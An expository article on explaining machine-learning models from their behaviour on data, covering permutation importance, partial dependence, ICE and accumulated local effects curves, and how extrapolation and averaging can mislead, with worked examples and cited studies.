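# Explaining a model from its behaviour on a dataset: permutation importance, partial dependence, Shapley values, integrated gradients and their common limit

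## What it means to explain a model from a dataset

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output using a rule that a learning algorithm fitted to examples. In many models, such as neural networks, the rule consists of so many fitted numbers that nobody can follow it, even if they can see every number. Explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, is the field that tries to make such models understandable. Many of its methods work from the model's behaviour. A practitioner runs the model on a set of inputs, or on altered copies of them, and summarises the results in a few numbers or a curve. Permutation importance, partial dependence, Shapley values and integrated gradients are four well-known methods of this kind.

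*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts strokes. A physician wants to know which features drove a prediction she disagrees with, an insurer wants a model that applicants cannot game, a scientist is looking for unknown risk factors, and a patient wants to know what to change. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of those already using AI applied some explainability method, most often feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%).

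These users get a summary of the model's outputs on particular inputs, but they usually want a statement about the model in general. Inferring that statement from the summary requires some care.

### The model, the data and the support

A trained model is a function f that maps a list of features x = (x1, ..., xd), such as a patient's age, blood pressure and body-mass index (BMI), to a single output f(x), such as the predicted probability of stroke. It returns an output for every input in the right format, including inputs that no hospital will ever record, for example an age of 4 with a BMI of 55.

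The data distribution μ gives the probability of each input occurring in practice, and its support is the region of input space where μ puts any probability. Because features depend on one another, the support is usually much smaller than the set of all combinations of their values. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) calls this larger set the extended support. It contains every combination of the values that the individual features take in the data, whether or not those values occur together. For data that lie on a ring in the plane, the extended support is the whole square around the ring, including the hole and the corners.

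Training constrains f only on the support. The learning algorithm picks, from a class of candidate functions, one with a low average loss (the penalty for a wrong output) on a sample from μ, and the developer then checks its accuracy on a fresh sample from μ. The values of f outside the support result from the choice of class and algorithm, and the test doesn't measure them. A prediction at an input far from all the training data is an extrapolation. "Out of distribution" is a wider term for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the one used for training or for the explanation. For example, patients at a clinic that treats mostly elderly people are out of distribution for a model trained on the general population, though all of them may lie inside the support.

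Freiesleben separates explanations of the model from explanations of the phenomenon it models. If the predicted stroke risk rises with BMI, that is a fact about f, and it doesn't show that losing weight prevents strokes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) draws a similar distinction, since its causal claims concern only the technical system that leads from the model's inputs to its output, not causes in the outside world. A fact about f is enough for the physician with her disputed prediction, but the scientist needs an explanation of the phenomenon.

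### From one prediction to a claim about the model

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number meant to express how much it contributes to the model's output or accuracy. A feature can affect the output without improving accuracy at all. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted, so its predictions varied with the features, and an attribution score based on predictions reflected this. A score based on test loss rated every feature as irrelevant, since none of them helped the model predict new data. Both scores are correct, but anyone who mistakes one for the other will misjudge what the features contribute.

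*Beyond Attribution* (2024) lists other forms of explanation: sufficient conditions, which help a user anticipate the output on unseen inputs, and counterfactuals, which show how particular changes to the input would change the prediction. Freiesleben gives the example of a patient with a high predicted risk of stroke, whose prediction would have been "no stroke" if her BMI had been 27 instead of 33.

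An explanation of one prediction, like this patient's, is local. A global conclusion is a claim about what the model does on all inputs of some kind, and researchers disagree about which kind. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, write that global explanations interpret the model "for the entire input space". For Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, global interpretability concerns behaviour across the entire dataset. In another paper, which shares four authors with the 2019 one, Molnar and colleagues refer to the expected behaviour over the data distribution. The difference between the input space and the distribution is large. A dataset is a sample from the distribution, so an average over the dataset can estimate an average over the distribution. The entire input space also includes inputs outside the distribution's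 support, which the dataset does not cover.

People often reach global conclusions by averaging local explanations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how scientists routinely compute a feature's attribution for many data points, average the absolute values, and discard the features with a small mean. The attribution method was designed for single predictions, and nobody had shown that a small mean makes a feature safe to discard.

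### The common form

Underneath, the methods have a good deal in common. Scholbeck and colleagues break them down into four stages, which they call sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. In slightly different terms:

1. Choose the reference data, the set of inputs over which to compute the explanation. This may be a whole test set, a few hundred records or a single input.
2. Derive the query points from it. A query point is any input, real or altered, at which the method runs the model.
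3. Run f at every query point.
4. Compress the outputs into a few numbers or a curve.

Suppose someone wants to measure how much the stroke model depends on blood pressure. She takes 500 patient records, replaces each patient's blood pressure with that of another patient picked at random, runs f on the original and altered records, and averages the size of the change in output. The reference data are the 500 records, the query points are the 1,000 inputs, perhaps half of which match no real patient, and the summary is the average. That average depends only on the 1,000 outputs, so a second model with the same outputs at those points would receive the same explanation, even if it behaved differently on other inputs.

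Much of the variety among methods arises at the second stage. Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods work by simulating the removal of features, and that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines (such as the prediction or the loss), and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, and the researchers recombined them to build more than 60 new methods.

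The model f normally needs a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Marginal sampling draws the replacement without regard to the other features, as in the blood-pressure example. Conditional sampling draws only from values that occur together with the other features' values, so a frail patient of 90 gets the blood pressure of someone similar. Another option, which takes less computation, is to use the value from a baseline, a fixed input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. Gradient-based methods don't remove features outright. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input value changes, and Covert and colleagues describe these methods as considering infinitesimally small perturbations of the input. They also fit the four stages, provided that "running f" includes computing its gradient.

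A sample also brings ordinary noise, which *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) calls sampling variability. Another 500 patients would give a somewhat different number. More data reduce that error, but not the error from choosing the wrong kind of query point.

### Four models that fit the same data

To see the problem, suppose a door has two sensors, whose readings are the features x1 and x2, with 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed". The sensors agree as long as both work, so the only inputs that occur are (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. The target, whether the door is actually open, equals the shared reading.

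Four models fit these data without error. One returns x1 and another returns x2. The third, x1 AND x2, returns 1 only if both readings are 1, and the fourth, x1 OR x2, returns 1 if at least one reading is 1.

| Input (x1, x2) | How often it occurs | f = x1 | f = x2 | f = x1 AND x2 | f = x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | half of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | half of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
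| (1,0) | never | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four models give identical outputs on the support and differ only on (1,0) and (0,1). They are the only rules with outputs of 0 or 1 that fit the data, because the data determine the first two rows of the table and leave either output possible in each of the other two. If the output can be any number, as with a predicted probability, infinitely many rules fit, including the average of x1 and x2. All four models have perfect accuracy on any test set from the same distribution, so more readings from working sensors would not distinguish them.

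The difference can still matter. If the output controls a burglar alarm and the second sensor sticks at 0, a burglar opening the door produces the input (1,0). The alarm then goes off under f = x1 and under x1 OR x2, but not under the other two functions.

Marginal and conditional sampling also give different results here. Suppose we start from (1,1) and replace x2. Marginal sampling draws from all recorded values of x2, so half of the time it yields (1,0), which no working pair of sensors produces. Conditional sampling draws only from the records with x1 = 1, so it always yields (1,1).

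### Three ways for a summary to mislead

**Some query points lie far from any data.** If a model predicts a medicine dose from height and weight, shuffling the heights among the patients can produce a person who weighs 80 kilograms and is 85 centimetres tall. The model extrapolates a dose for this person, which counts as much in the average as a real patient's dose. Molnar and colleagues describe this as a general problem with dependent features, and add that it can also occur when features are independent. Many software packages vary a feature over an evenly spaced grid by default. If a few people in the data have incomes in the millions, most points on an income grid fall between their incomes and everyone else's.

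Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. Molnar and colleagues grant that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is to a feature outside the data distribution. It suits the alarm's manufacturer, because a broken sensor produces the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), but not a hospital that wants to know what drives the doses of its actual patients.

**The model is never queried in the region of interest.** An estate agent explains a house-price model using last year's sales of city flats. He finds that garden size makes almost no difference to the predicted price, and he tells this to a client with a farmhouse. Every query point is realistic and the summary may be correct for flats, but the agent is wrong to apply it to a kind of property that was absent from the reference data.

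We can avoid unrealistic query points by querying only inputs on the data's support. In the door data, those are (0,0) and (1,1), but all four models agree on both. Anyone who wants to tell the models apart has to query inputs that have never occurred, and so has to decide first whether the models' behaviour on such inputs matters.

**Averaging hides differences between inputs.** Suppose a model predicts electricity demand in a city with cold winters and hot summers. A warmer day lowers the predicted demand in January, when people heat their homes, and raises it in July, when they run air conditioning. Averaged over the year, the two effects can nearly cancel, so temperature can look unimportant even though the model depends on it every day. Molnar and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation where one feature raised or lowered the target depending on the sign of another. The first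 feature's average curve was almost flat.

This can happen with ordinary query points and in ordinary applications. The door models have a milder version of it. Under x1 AND x2, switching x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output only if x2 is 1, so any single number for x1 combines the cases where x2 is 0 and where it is 1. Keeping the individual results next to the average shows such differences, but only among the inputs that were queried.

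## Permutation importance: shuffling one feature and measuring the loss

Permutation importance scores a feature by how much the model's loss rises when someone scrambles that feature's values. In 2001, Breiman, in *Random Forests*, introduced it for the type of model in the title. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features and returns the typical outcome among the training examples that gave the same answers. A random forest is a large collection of such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data, which vote on the final answer. The examples that a tree did not train on are its out-of-bag examples, and they serve as a test set for that tree. Breiman's procedure for feature j runs as follows:

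1. Grow a tree, and shuffle the values of feature j among its out-of-bag examples. The other features and the correct answers stay where they are.
2. Run the altered examples through the tree and record its votes.
3. Repeat for every tree, and take the most common vote for each example.
4. Report the percentage by which the error rate of these votes exceeds the error rate without shuffling.

According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler stopped using the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They instead recommended the margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class.

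Nothing in the idea depends on trees. For any model f, any loss L and N labelled records (x_i, y_i), the importance of feature j is

VI_j = (1/N) Σ_i [ L(y_i, f(x_i^π)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ],

where x_i^π is record i after a random shuffle of the jth column. This is marginal sampling. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, so a score of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. They also average over every pair of different records, which removes the luck of one particular shuffle.

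### Training, held-out and shifted data

A score computed on the training data partly reflects what the model memorised. The overfitted model from the last section would seem to rely heavily on its 20 random features if one shuffled them in the training set, because shuffling destroys the memorised fit, which doesn't exist on new data. Breiman avoided this problem by using out-of-bag examples. Fisher and colleagues prove that held-out data are not strictly necessary if the class of candidate models is simple enough for the sample size, because the in-sample estimate is then close to the true value for all of them at once. This guarantee weakens as the class becomes more flexible.

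Data from a different distribution change both the starting loss and the values that a shuffle can put into a record. The score can even turn negative. Fisher and colleagues explain that this can happen when a model treats a feature and the outcome as positively related but they are negatively related. For example, if a model learned in one region that larger houses sell faster, shuffling the sizes may improve its predictions in a region where larger houses sell more slowly.

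### The four door models

The four door models from the last section make the calculation easy. Their loss on the original data is zero, so the score is simply the loss after shuffling. (The ratio version would divide by zero.)

Suppose f = x1 AND x2 with squared loss, and we shuffle x1. A quarter of the time, a record that began as (1,1), with the door open, becomes (0,1). The model wrongly returns 0, so the loss is 1. Another quarter of the time, a record that began as (0,0) becomes (1,0), and the model correctly returns 0. In the remaining half, the new value equals the old one. The average loss is 1/4. Under x1 OR x2, the errors occur at (1,0) instead of (0,1), so the average loss is again 1/4. Under f = x1 both changes cause errors, and under f = x2 neither does. Each pair below gives the score of x1 and then the score of x2.

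| Model | Marginal shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Marginal shuffling, second sensor stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | (1/2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| f = x2 | (0, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| f = x1 AND x2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| f = x1 OR x2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0) |

Marginal shuffling distinguishes f = x1 from f = x2, which no accuracy test on working sensors could do. But it gives AND and OR the same scores, even though they return opposite outputs at both of the inputs where errors can arise. A sensor can also score zero and still be informative. Under f = x1, the second sensor scores 0, but its reading alone would be enough to tell whether the door is open.

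Conditional shuffling never changes a record here, so every score is zero. The zeros are correct in that neither reading adds information to the other, but discarding both features would leave nothing to predict from.

The last column uses the same models, but the reference data come from a period when the second sensor was stuck at 0 and the door was open half the time. Both f = x2 and the AND model return 0 for every record and miss every opening. Shuffling either feature changes none of their outputs, so both features get zero importance in both models, even though f = x2 uses x2.

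Breiman had already noticed that adding a feature with a high score may barely improve a model. In his diabetes data, variable 2 had the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. He explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest picks them about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by about the same amount, even though the second adds nothing once the first is in the model.

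### A simulation with known coefficients

The door models were given, but in practice people usually fit a model and read its importance scores as information about the relationship in the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, treat the fitted model's score as an estimate of the score that the true relationship would receive. They contrast this with a "model audit", which only summarises what a fixed model does.

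To have a known target, they generated data from the equation

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All features are independent except x1 and x2, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. To generate them, two correlated normal values are each converted to their quantile, so both features remain uniform but tend to be high or low together. All features have the same spread, so the correct ranking under marginal shuffling follows the coefficients, with x1 to x5 tied.

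*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the first version of the same paper, reports rankings from 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 observations each. With no correlation, the order was correct for random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models. At a correlation of 0.9, it stayed correct for the linear models, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and frequently above x9, even though x9 has a larger coefficient.

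More data only partly helped. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. Weak correlations stopped mattering in the larger samples. At strong correlations, more data lowered the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, but never below 5, although the coefficients imply 4.

For linear models fitted by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, a short theorem explains why they escape. The average score over all shuffles, as a sum over the records, is

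2 β_j² Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j)²,

where β_j is the fitted coefficient and x̄_j is the feature's mean. To see why, write the rise in squared loss as the squared change in the prediction plus a term that multiplies this change by the original error. Least squares makes the errors sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term averages out. The change in the prediction is β_j times the difference between the old and new values, and the squared difference between two random draws is on average twice the variance. Correlations between features don't appear anywhere in the formula. Dividing by N gives the right answer for the door model f = x1 as well: the coefficient is 1, the variance is 1/4, and the score is 1/2.

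The linear models also had the advantage that the true equation was linear, so a plane that fits the data near the diagonal, where x1 and x2 are similar, fits everywhere else too.

### How a forest extrapolates

Hooker and Mentch trace the forests' error in a smaller example, where y is x1 plus a little noise and x2 has no effect. The two features again have a correlation of 0.9, and they train each forest on 200 points.

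1. The points lie in a band along the diagonal of the square. Within the band, a split on x2 separates high from low outcomes almost as well as a split on x1, so the trees use both.
2. Each tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each. A rectangle that covers the empty bottom-right corner, where x1 is high and x2 is low, must also reach some part of the band.
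3. If it stretches sideways from the bottom-left end of the band, the prediction is close to 0. If it stretches down from the top-right end, the prediction is close to 1, which is roughly correct.
4. The forest averages trees of both kinds, so its prediction in the corner is too low. In the opposite corner it is too high.
5. Shuffling x2 moves many records out of the band and towards these corners. Their predictions change although y does not depend on x2, the loss rises, and x2 receives a high score.

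This alone doesn't explain why x1 and x2 both gained in the larger simulation, where both have an effect. Hooker and Mentch suggest that together the pair carries a stronger signal, so the trees split on one or the other more often and follow the trend more closely near the edges of the data. The problem with the neural networks was variability. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data differed more with distance from the band.

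The forest's high score for x2 accurately describes the forest, whose output in the corners varies with x2. But it is a wrong estimate of x2's importance in the equation and a poor guide to how the forest behaves on real records. This does practical harm when someone uses the scores to drop features. Hooker and colleagues describe a common procedure that repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked feature, which could keep both x1 and x2 while discarding features that predict better.

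### Shuffling among plausible values

Hooker and colleagues point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender means querying the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Conditional permutation avoids this by drawing the new value from the feature's distribution given the other features. The score then measures how much the model's accuracy depends on information that only this feature supplies. Researchers working on Shapley values have long disagreed about whether this is the right thing to measure. Conditional permutation also requires a second model to describe how the feature depends on all the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this distribution exactly in their simulation, but that is very rarely possible with real data.

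Knockoffs are a stricter version of the same idea. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. It is constructed so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. Statisticians invented knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false selections, but they can also replace the shuffled values in permutation importance.

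*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three new procedures. The first builds on a suggestion by Fisher and colleagues to predict the feature from the others by regression, shuffle the prediction errors among the records, and add them back to the predictions. This keeps most new points near the data, but some still land outside its support. The new procedure therefore converts each feature to its quantiles and these to values on a standard normal curve, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts the result back, so new values stay within the feature's observed range. The second procedure generates knockoffs on the same normal scale. The third follows accumulated local effects plots in moving the feature only between the ends of a narrow interval around its actual value, and averages the squared changes or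 squared slopes.

If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, the first procedure provably yields points with the same distribution as the originals, and the second yields valid knockoffs. Many datasets don't meet this condition. One example is a set of points spread evenly around a ring. The regression predicts the same middle value of x1 for every value of x2, because the left and right sides of the ring average to it. The errors contain all the variation in x1, so shuffling them puts points in the hole and the corners, just as ordinary shuffling does.

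Borgonovo and colleagues also link permutation importance to the total sensitivity index, a measure from the study of computer simulations. A feature's total index τ_j is the variance of the output that remains, on average, once all other features are fixed. Suppose that the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly. The original loss is then zero, and the loss after shuffling is the squared change in the output. Under conditional shuffling, the old and new values are two independent draws from the same distribution with the other features fixed, so the expected squared change is twice the variance:

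VI_j = 2τ_j.

Marginal shuffling gives twice a different index, which is zero only if the model ignores the feature over the range of the data. The conditional index can be zero even for a feature the model uses, as it is for all four door models.

For their main test, the researchers reused the ten-feature equation but took 2τ_j as the correct score. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, this score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for x1 and x2. They then rank below x7 (0.044), whose coefficient is half as large, and above only x6, which has no effect. Hooker and colleagues compared marginal scores with the coefficients, so they treated x1 and x2 as equal in importance to x3, x4 and x5. A method can therefore pass one test and fail the other, as marginal shuffling does with a linear model.

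Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 observations, both the shuffled errors and the knockoffs came close to the conditional target for linear models and neural networks, but the results for forests varied more. The interval-based indices did worse. One gave the wrong ranking, and the other scored x1 and x2 as if they were uncorrelated. Under marginal shuffling, x1 and x2 gained importance in the forests but hardly at all in the neural networks, unlike in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. The two teams trained their networks with different software, and data near the diagonal barely constrain a network's predictions in the corners.

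The Boston Housing data, with 506 records and 13 features, gave a more extreme example. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained about 92% of the variance in house values on test data. Marginal shuffling gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, a score of about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so after the shuffle the model's squared error was more than twice the error from predicting the average value for every house. Shuffling the errors on the normal scale reduced the score to 0.72. The model is linear in its coefficients, but the products make its predictions grow rapidly away from the data, so the earlier theorem does not rule out this problem. Knockoffs gave a score of 54, and because the correct score is unknown, the gap between 0.72 and 54 is hard to interpret. The forest was the most affected model in the simulation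 but changed much less on these data.

### Fitting a new model

Refitting the model avoids querying it at implausible points, without requiring a model of the features. The simplest version leaves the feature out, trains again and measures how much the loss rises. Bladen and Cutler (2024), in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, note that analysts of ordinary regressions often judge a variable this way. Another version shuffles the feature in the training data before retraining, which keeps the number of features the same and makes the refitted model easier to compare statistically with the original. Both versions need at least one extra training run per feature.

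Fisher and colleagues call these scores "algorithm reliance" because they compare two models that share only the algorithm that produced them. The scores therefore don't describe the original model. If we remove x1 from the door data, retraining gives f = x2 with no loss of accuracy, whichever of the four models we started with. The score for x1 is then zero, even if the alarm in the building uses f = x1.

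Hooker and Mentch show that for linear models whose features depend linearly on each other, conditional permutation and the refitting methods all measure nearly the same quantity, up to a factor of 2. That quantity is the squared coefficient times the variation in the feature that the other features can't predict. In their simulation, these methods agreed on the ranking across forests, networks and linear models, and all of them rated x1 and x2 lower as the correlation rose. They recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features and refitting to find out whether a group matters jointly. Removing both door readings, for example, leaves 1/2 as the best prediction for every record and raises the squared loss from 0 to 1/4.

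On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high on a random forest's standard out-of-bag score but quite low when the feature was shuffled and the model refitted. This fits the pattern for correlated features, though nobody knows the correct ranking for these data.

Refitting can mislead too. Hooker and colleagues warn that when the signal in the data is weak, a shuffled feature can substantially improve a model's accuracy despite being pure noise. Mentch and Zhou (2022) develop this finding into "a cautionary tale of variable importance" in *Getting Better from Worse*. Hooker and colleagues regard drawing the feature's values conditionally on the others and then training a new model as "essentially the gold standard". This requires both a model of the features and additional training.

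### Importance across equally good models

If several models fit the data equally well, a feature's importance may depend on which one the analyst trained. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. They fix a class of models and a reference model, then collect every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. The feature's model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest importance within this set. If even the highest value is small, the analyst can discard the feature with little increase in loss. If the lowest value is large, every accurate model in the class depends on the feature.

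The four door models all belong to the set with ε = 0, and their scores for x1 run from 0 to 1/2. The range also depends on the class of models. If we admit every linear rule, f = x1 + k(x1 − x2) fits the data perfectly for any k, because x1 and x2 are equal whenever the sensors work. Its score for x1 under marginal shuffling is (1 + k)²/2, which has no upper limit. All of that importance comes from the two inputs that never occur, so the range has the same weakness as the score it uses. Fisher and colleagues also offer a conditional version, which Hooker and colleagues favour for this reason.

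Computing the range is difficult for complex models, and it was an open problem for neural networks when Fisher and colleagues wrote. They used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to apply the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores the risk of reoffending. Since they couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, they fitted a flexible class of models to its published scores and calculated how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion holds for COMPAS only if at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS.

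## Partial dependence: averaging predictions while one feature varies

A permutation score shows how much a model relies on a feature, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction. Partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in 2001, shows this with a curve. For each value of the feature, the curve gives the model's average prediction if every record in the data had that value. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence among the most popular techniques, together with permutation importance and accumulated local effects, a later method for dependent features.

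### One curve per record, and their average

Write each record as x_i = (x_ij, r_i), where x_ij is its value of feature j and r_i contains all its other values. The procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of values v for feature j, such as its quantiles in the data.
2. Take one record, leave r_i as it is, replace x_ij with each v in turn, and run the model each time. The outputs form the record's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, ICE_i(v) = f(v, r_i).
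3. Repeat for all N records.
4. Average the curves at each v:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ_i ICE_i(v) = (1/N) Σ_i f(v, r_i).

The partial dependence curve is, by definition, the average of the ICE curves. The average came first, and *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) later proposed ICE plots to show the variation between individual curves that averaging hides.

In the stroke example, the curve's value at a BMI of 40 is the average predicted risk if all patients had a BMI of 40 and kept their own age and blood pressure. This is marginal sampling, as in permutation importance, except that every record receives the same value instead of a random one. The calculation does not use the true outcomes, so the curve describes the model's predictions and not their accuracy.

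### The door models

For the door data, half of the records have x2 = 0 and half have x2 = 1. The curve for x1 has only two points:

| Model | PD at x1 = 0 | PD at x1 = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f = x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| f = x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| f = x1 OR x2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

All four curves differ, whereas permutation importance could not separate AND from OR. This is because every model returns 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so the two points of its curve are f(0,1)/2 and (1 + f(1,0))/2. Anyone who knows this can calculate the model's outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), the two inputs that never occur, from the curve.

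Analysts often centre the curves because they are interested in the change, not the level. Goldstein and colleagues subtract from each ICE curve its value at a chosen point, usually the feature's smallest or largest value. Centring at x1 = 0 leaves only the last column of the table, where AND and OR look alike. The centred ICE curves look alike too, since under both models half are flat and half rise from 0 to 1. The only difference is that the rising curves belong to the records with x2 = 1 under AND and to those with x2 = 0 under OR. To see this, the analyst has to colour the curves by x2, which Goldstein and colleagues recommend when a second feature may matter.

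### A flat curve from a model that always responds

Now take the model f = x1·x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 equally often and independent of x1. Each record's ICE curve is a straight line with slope +1 or −1. Their average is

PD(v) = v × (average of x2) = 0,

so the partial dependence curve is flat at zero, although the prediction for every single record depends on x1.

Suppose next that 90% of the records have x2 = +1. The average of x2 is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the curve for the same model is a line with slope 0.8, although no individual record responds with that slope. If only 10% have x2 = +1, the slope is −0.8. A hospital group that runs one model at two sites could get a rising curve at one and a falling curve at the other.

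The curve depends on both the model and the mixture of records. It gives the average change in prediction if x1 rose by the same amount for everyone in this dataset, which may be what a planner needs. It doesn't give the change for any one person, or for a population with a different mixture.

Goldstein and colleagues found a flat partial dependence curve of this kind for treatment in data from a clinical trial on depression. They fitted a flexible tree-based model to 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, using treatment and 37 other features. The flat curve suggests that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But in the ICE curves, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married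 patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

Such differences can also be artifacts of the model. To check, the researchers fitted a version in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, generated new outcomes from it by reshuffling the signs of its errors, and trained the original type of model on those outcomes. They did this 19 times and placed the real ICE plot at random among the 19 artificial ones. If treatment effects were uniform, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The real plot stood out clearly. In a second test, on how the acidity of white wine relates to its quality scores, the real plot was much harder to identify.

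### Curves that leave the data

Averaging was the only problem in the x1·x2 example, because x1 and x2 were independent and every combination was realistic. When features are dependent, many query points also lie far from the data. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each ICE curve at the record's actual value, so viewers can see which parts are extrapolations. In the wine data, a neural network's predicted quality for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose again, but the rising part contained no actual wines.

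Apley's *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) shows how much this can distort the average. He generated 200 points close to the diagonal x1 = x2, set the outcome to x1 + x2² and fitted a regression tree that divided the plane into 100 rectangles. Near x1 = 0.2, the partial dependence curve was much too high. The calculation combines x1 = 0.2 with large values of x2. The data had no such points, and the tree's predictions there were far too high, for the same reason as the forest's in the last section.

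Conditional sampling averages only over records whose actual x1 is close to v. This keeps the query points near the data, but it attributes to x1 the effects of everything that varies with it. In Apley's example, records with a larger x1 also have a larger x2, so the conditional curve is roughly x1 + x1² instead of x1. For the door data, the conditional curve runs from 0 to 1 for all four models, including f = x2, which ignores x1.

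### Accumulated local effects, step by step

Apley's solution, which he later published with Zhu, is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. It averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. **Intervals.** Divide the range of feature j into K intervals with end points z_0, z_1, ..., z_K, usually chosen so that each contains about the same number of records.
2. **Local differences.** For each record in interval k, run the model with the feature at the upper end and again at the lower end, leave the other features alone, and subtract.
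3. **Conditional averaging.** Average these differences over the n_k records in the interval. Records from elsewhere don't enter, so the other features keep values that occur together with this value of feature j.
4. **Accumulation.** Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains v, and subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

As a formula, with k(v) for the interval that contains v,

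ALE_j(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [ f(z_k, r_i) − f(z_{k−1}, r_i) ] − constant.

The subtraction removes the influence of correlated features. For f = x1 + x2², each record's local difference is (z_k + x2²) − (z_{k−1} + x2²) = z_k − z_{k−1}. The x2² term cancels, so the accumulated curve is x1 up to a constant. The same holds for any model that is a sum of separate functions of its features.

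For the fitted tree, the ALE curves were close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs only two model runs per record, whereas partial dependence needs one per grid value, which is 25 times as many for a grid of 50 values.

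### What ALE cannot show

ALE has the same difficulty with interactions as partial dependence. For f = x1·x2 with independent features, the local slopes of +1 and −1 cancel in every interval, so the ALE curve is also flat. If the features are dependent, with x2 = −1 whenever x1 is negative and x2 = +1 whenever x1 is positive, the local slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The ALE curve is then V-shaped, although every record's ICE curve is a straight line. The ALE curve joins local slopes from different records, so it doesn't show how one record's prediction changes as x1 moves across the whole range.

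Apley discusses a smoother version, in which x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x1 is zero everywhere. The average of x2 among records with a given x1 is ρ·x1, and ALE accumulates that slope into the parabola ρ(x1² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 text omits the division by 2, which does not change the shape.) He argues that the parabola may be more revealing but calls the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret single-feature curves in isolation when the interaction is this strong. ALE also has a version for pairs of features, which shows their interaction. Apley does not expect people to plot interactions among three or more features.

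ALE also depends on having data points close together. The door sensors read only 0 or 1, and any comparison between those values with the other sensor held fixed uses (1,0) or (0,1). With a single interval from 0 to 1, the ALE curves rise by 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, the same as the centred partial dependence curves. The same happens on a smaller scale wherever an interval spans a gap in the data. The ALE curve does not extend beyond the smallest and largest observed values.

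### From the model to the process behind the data

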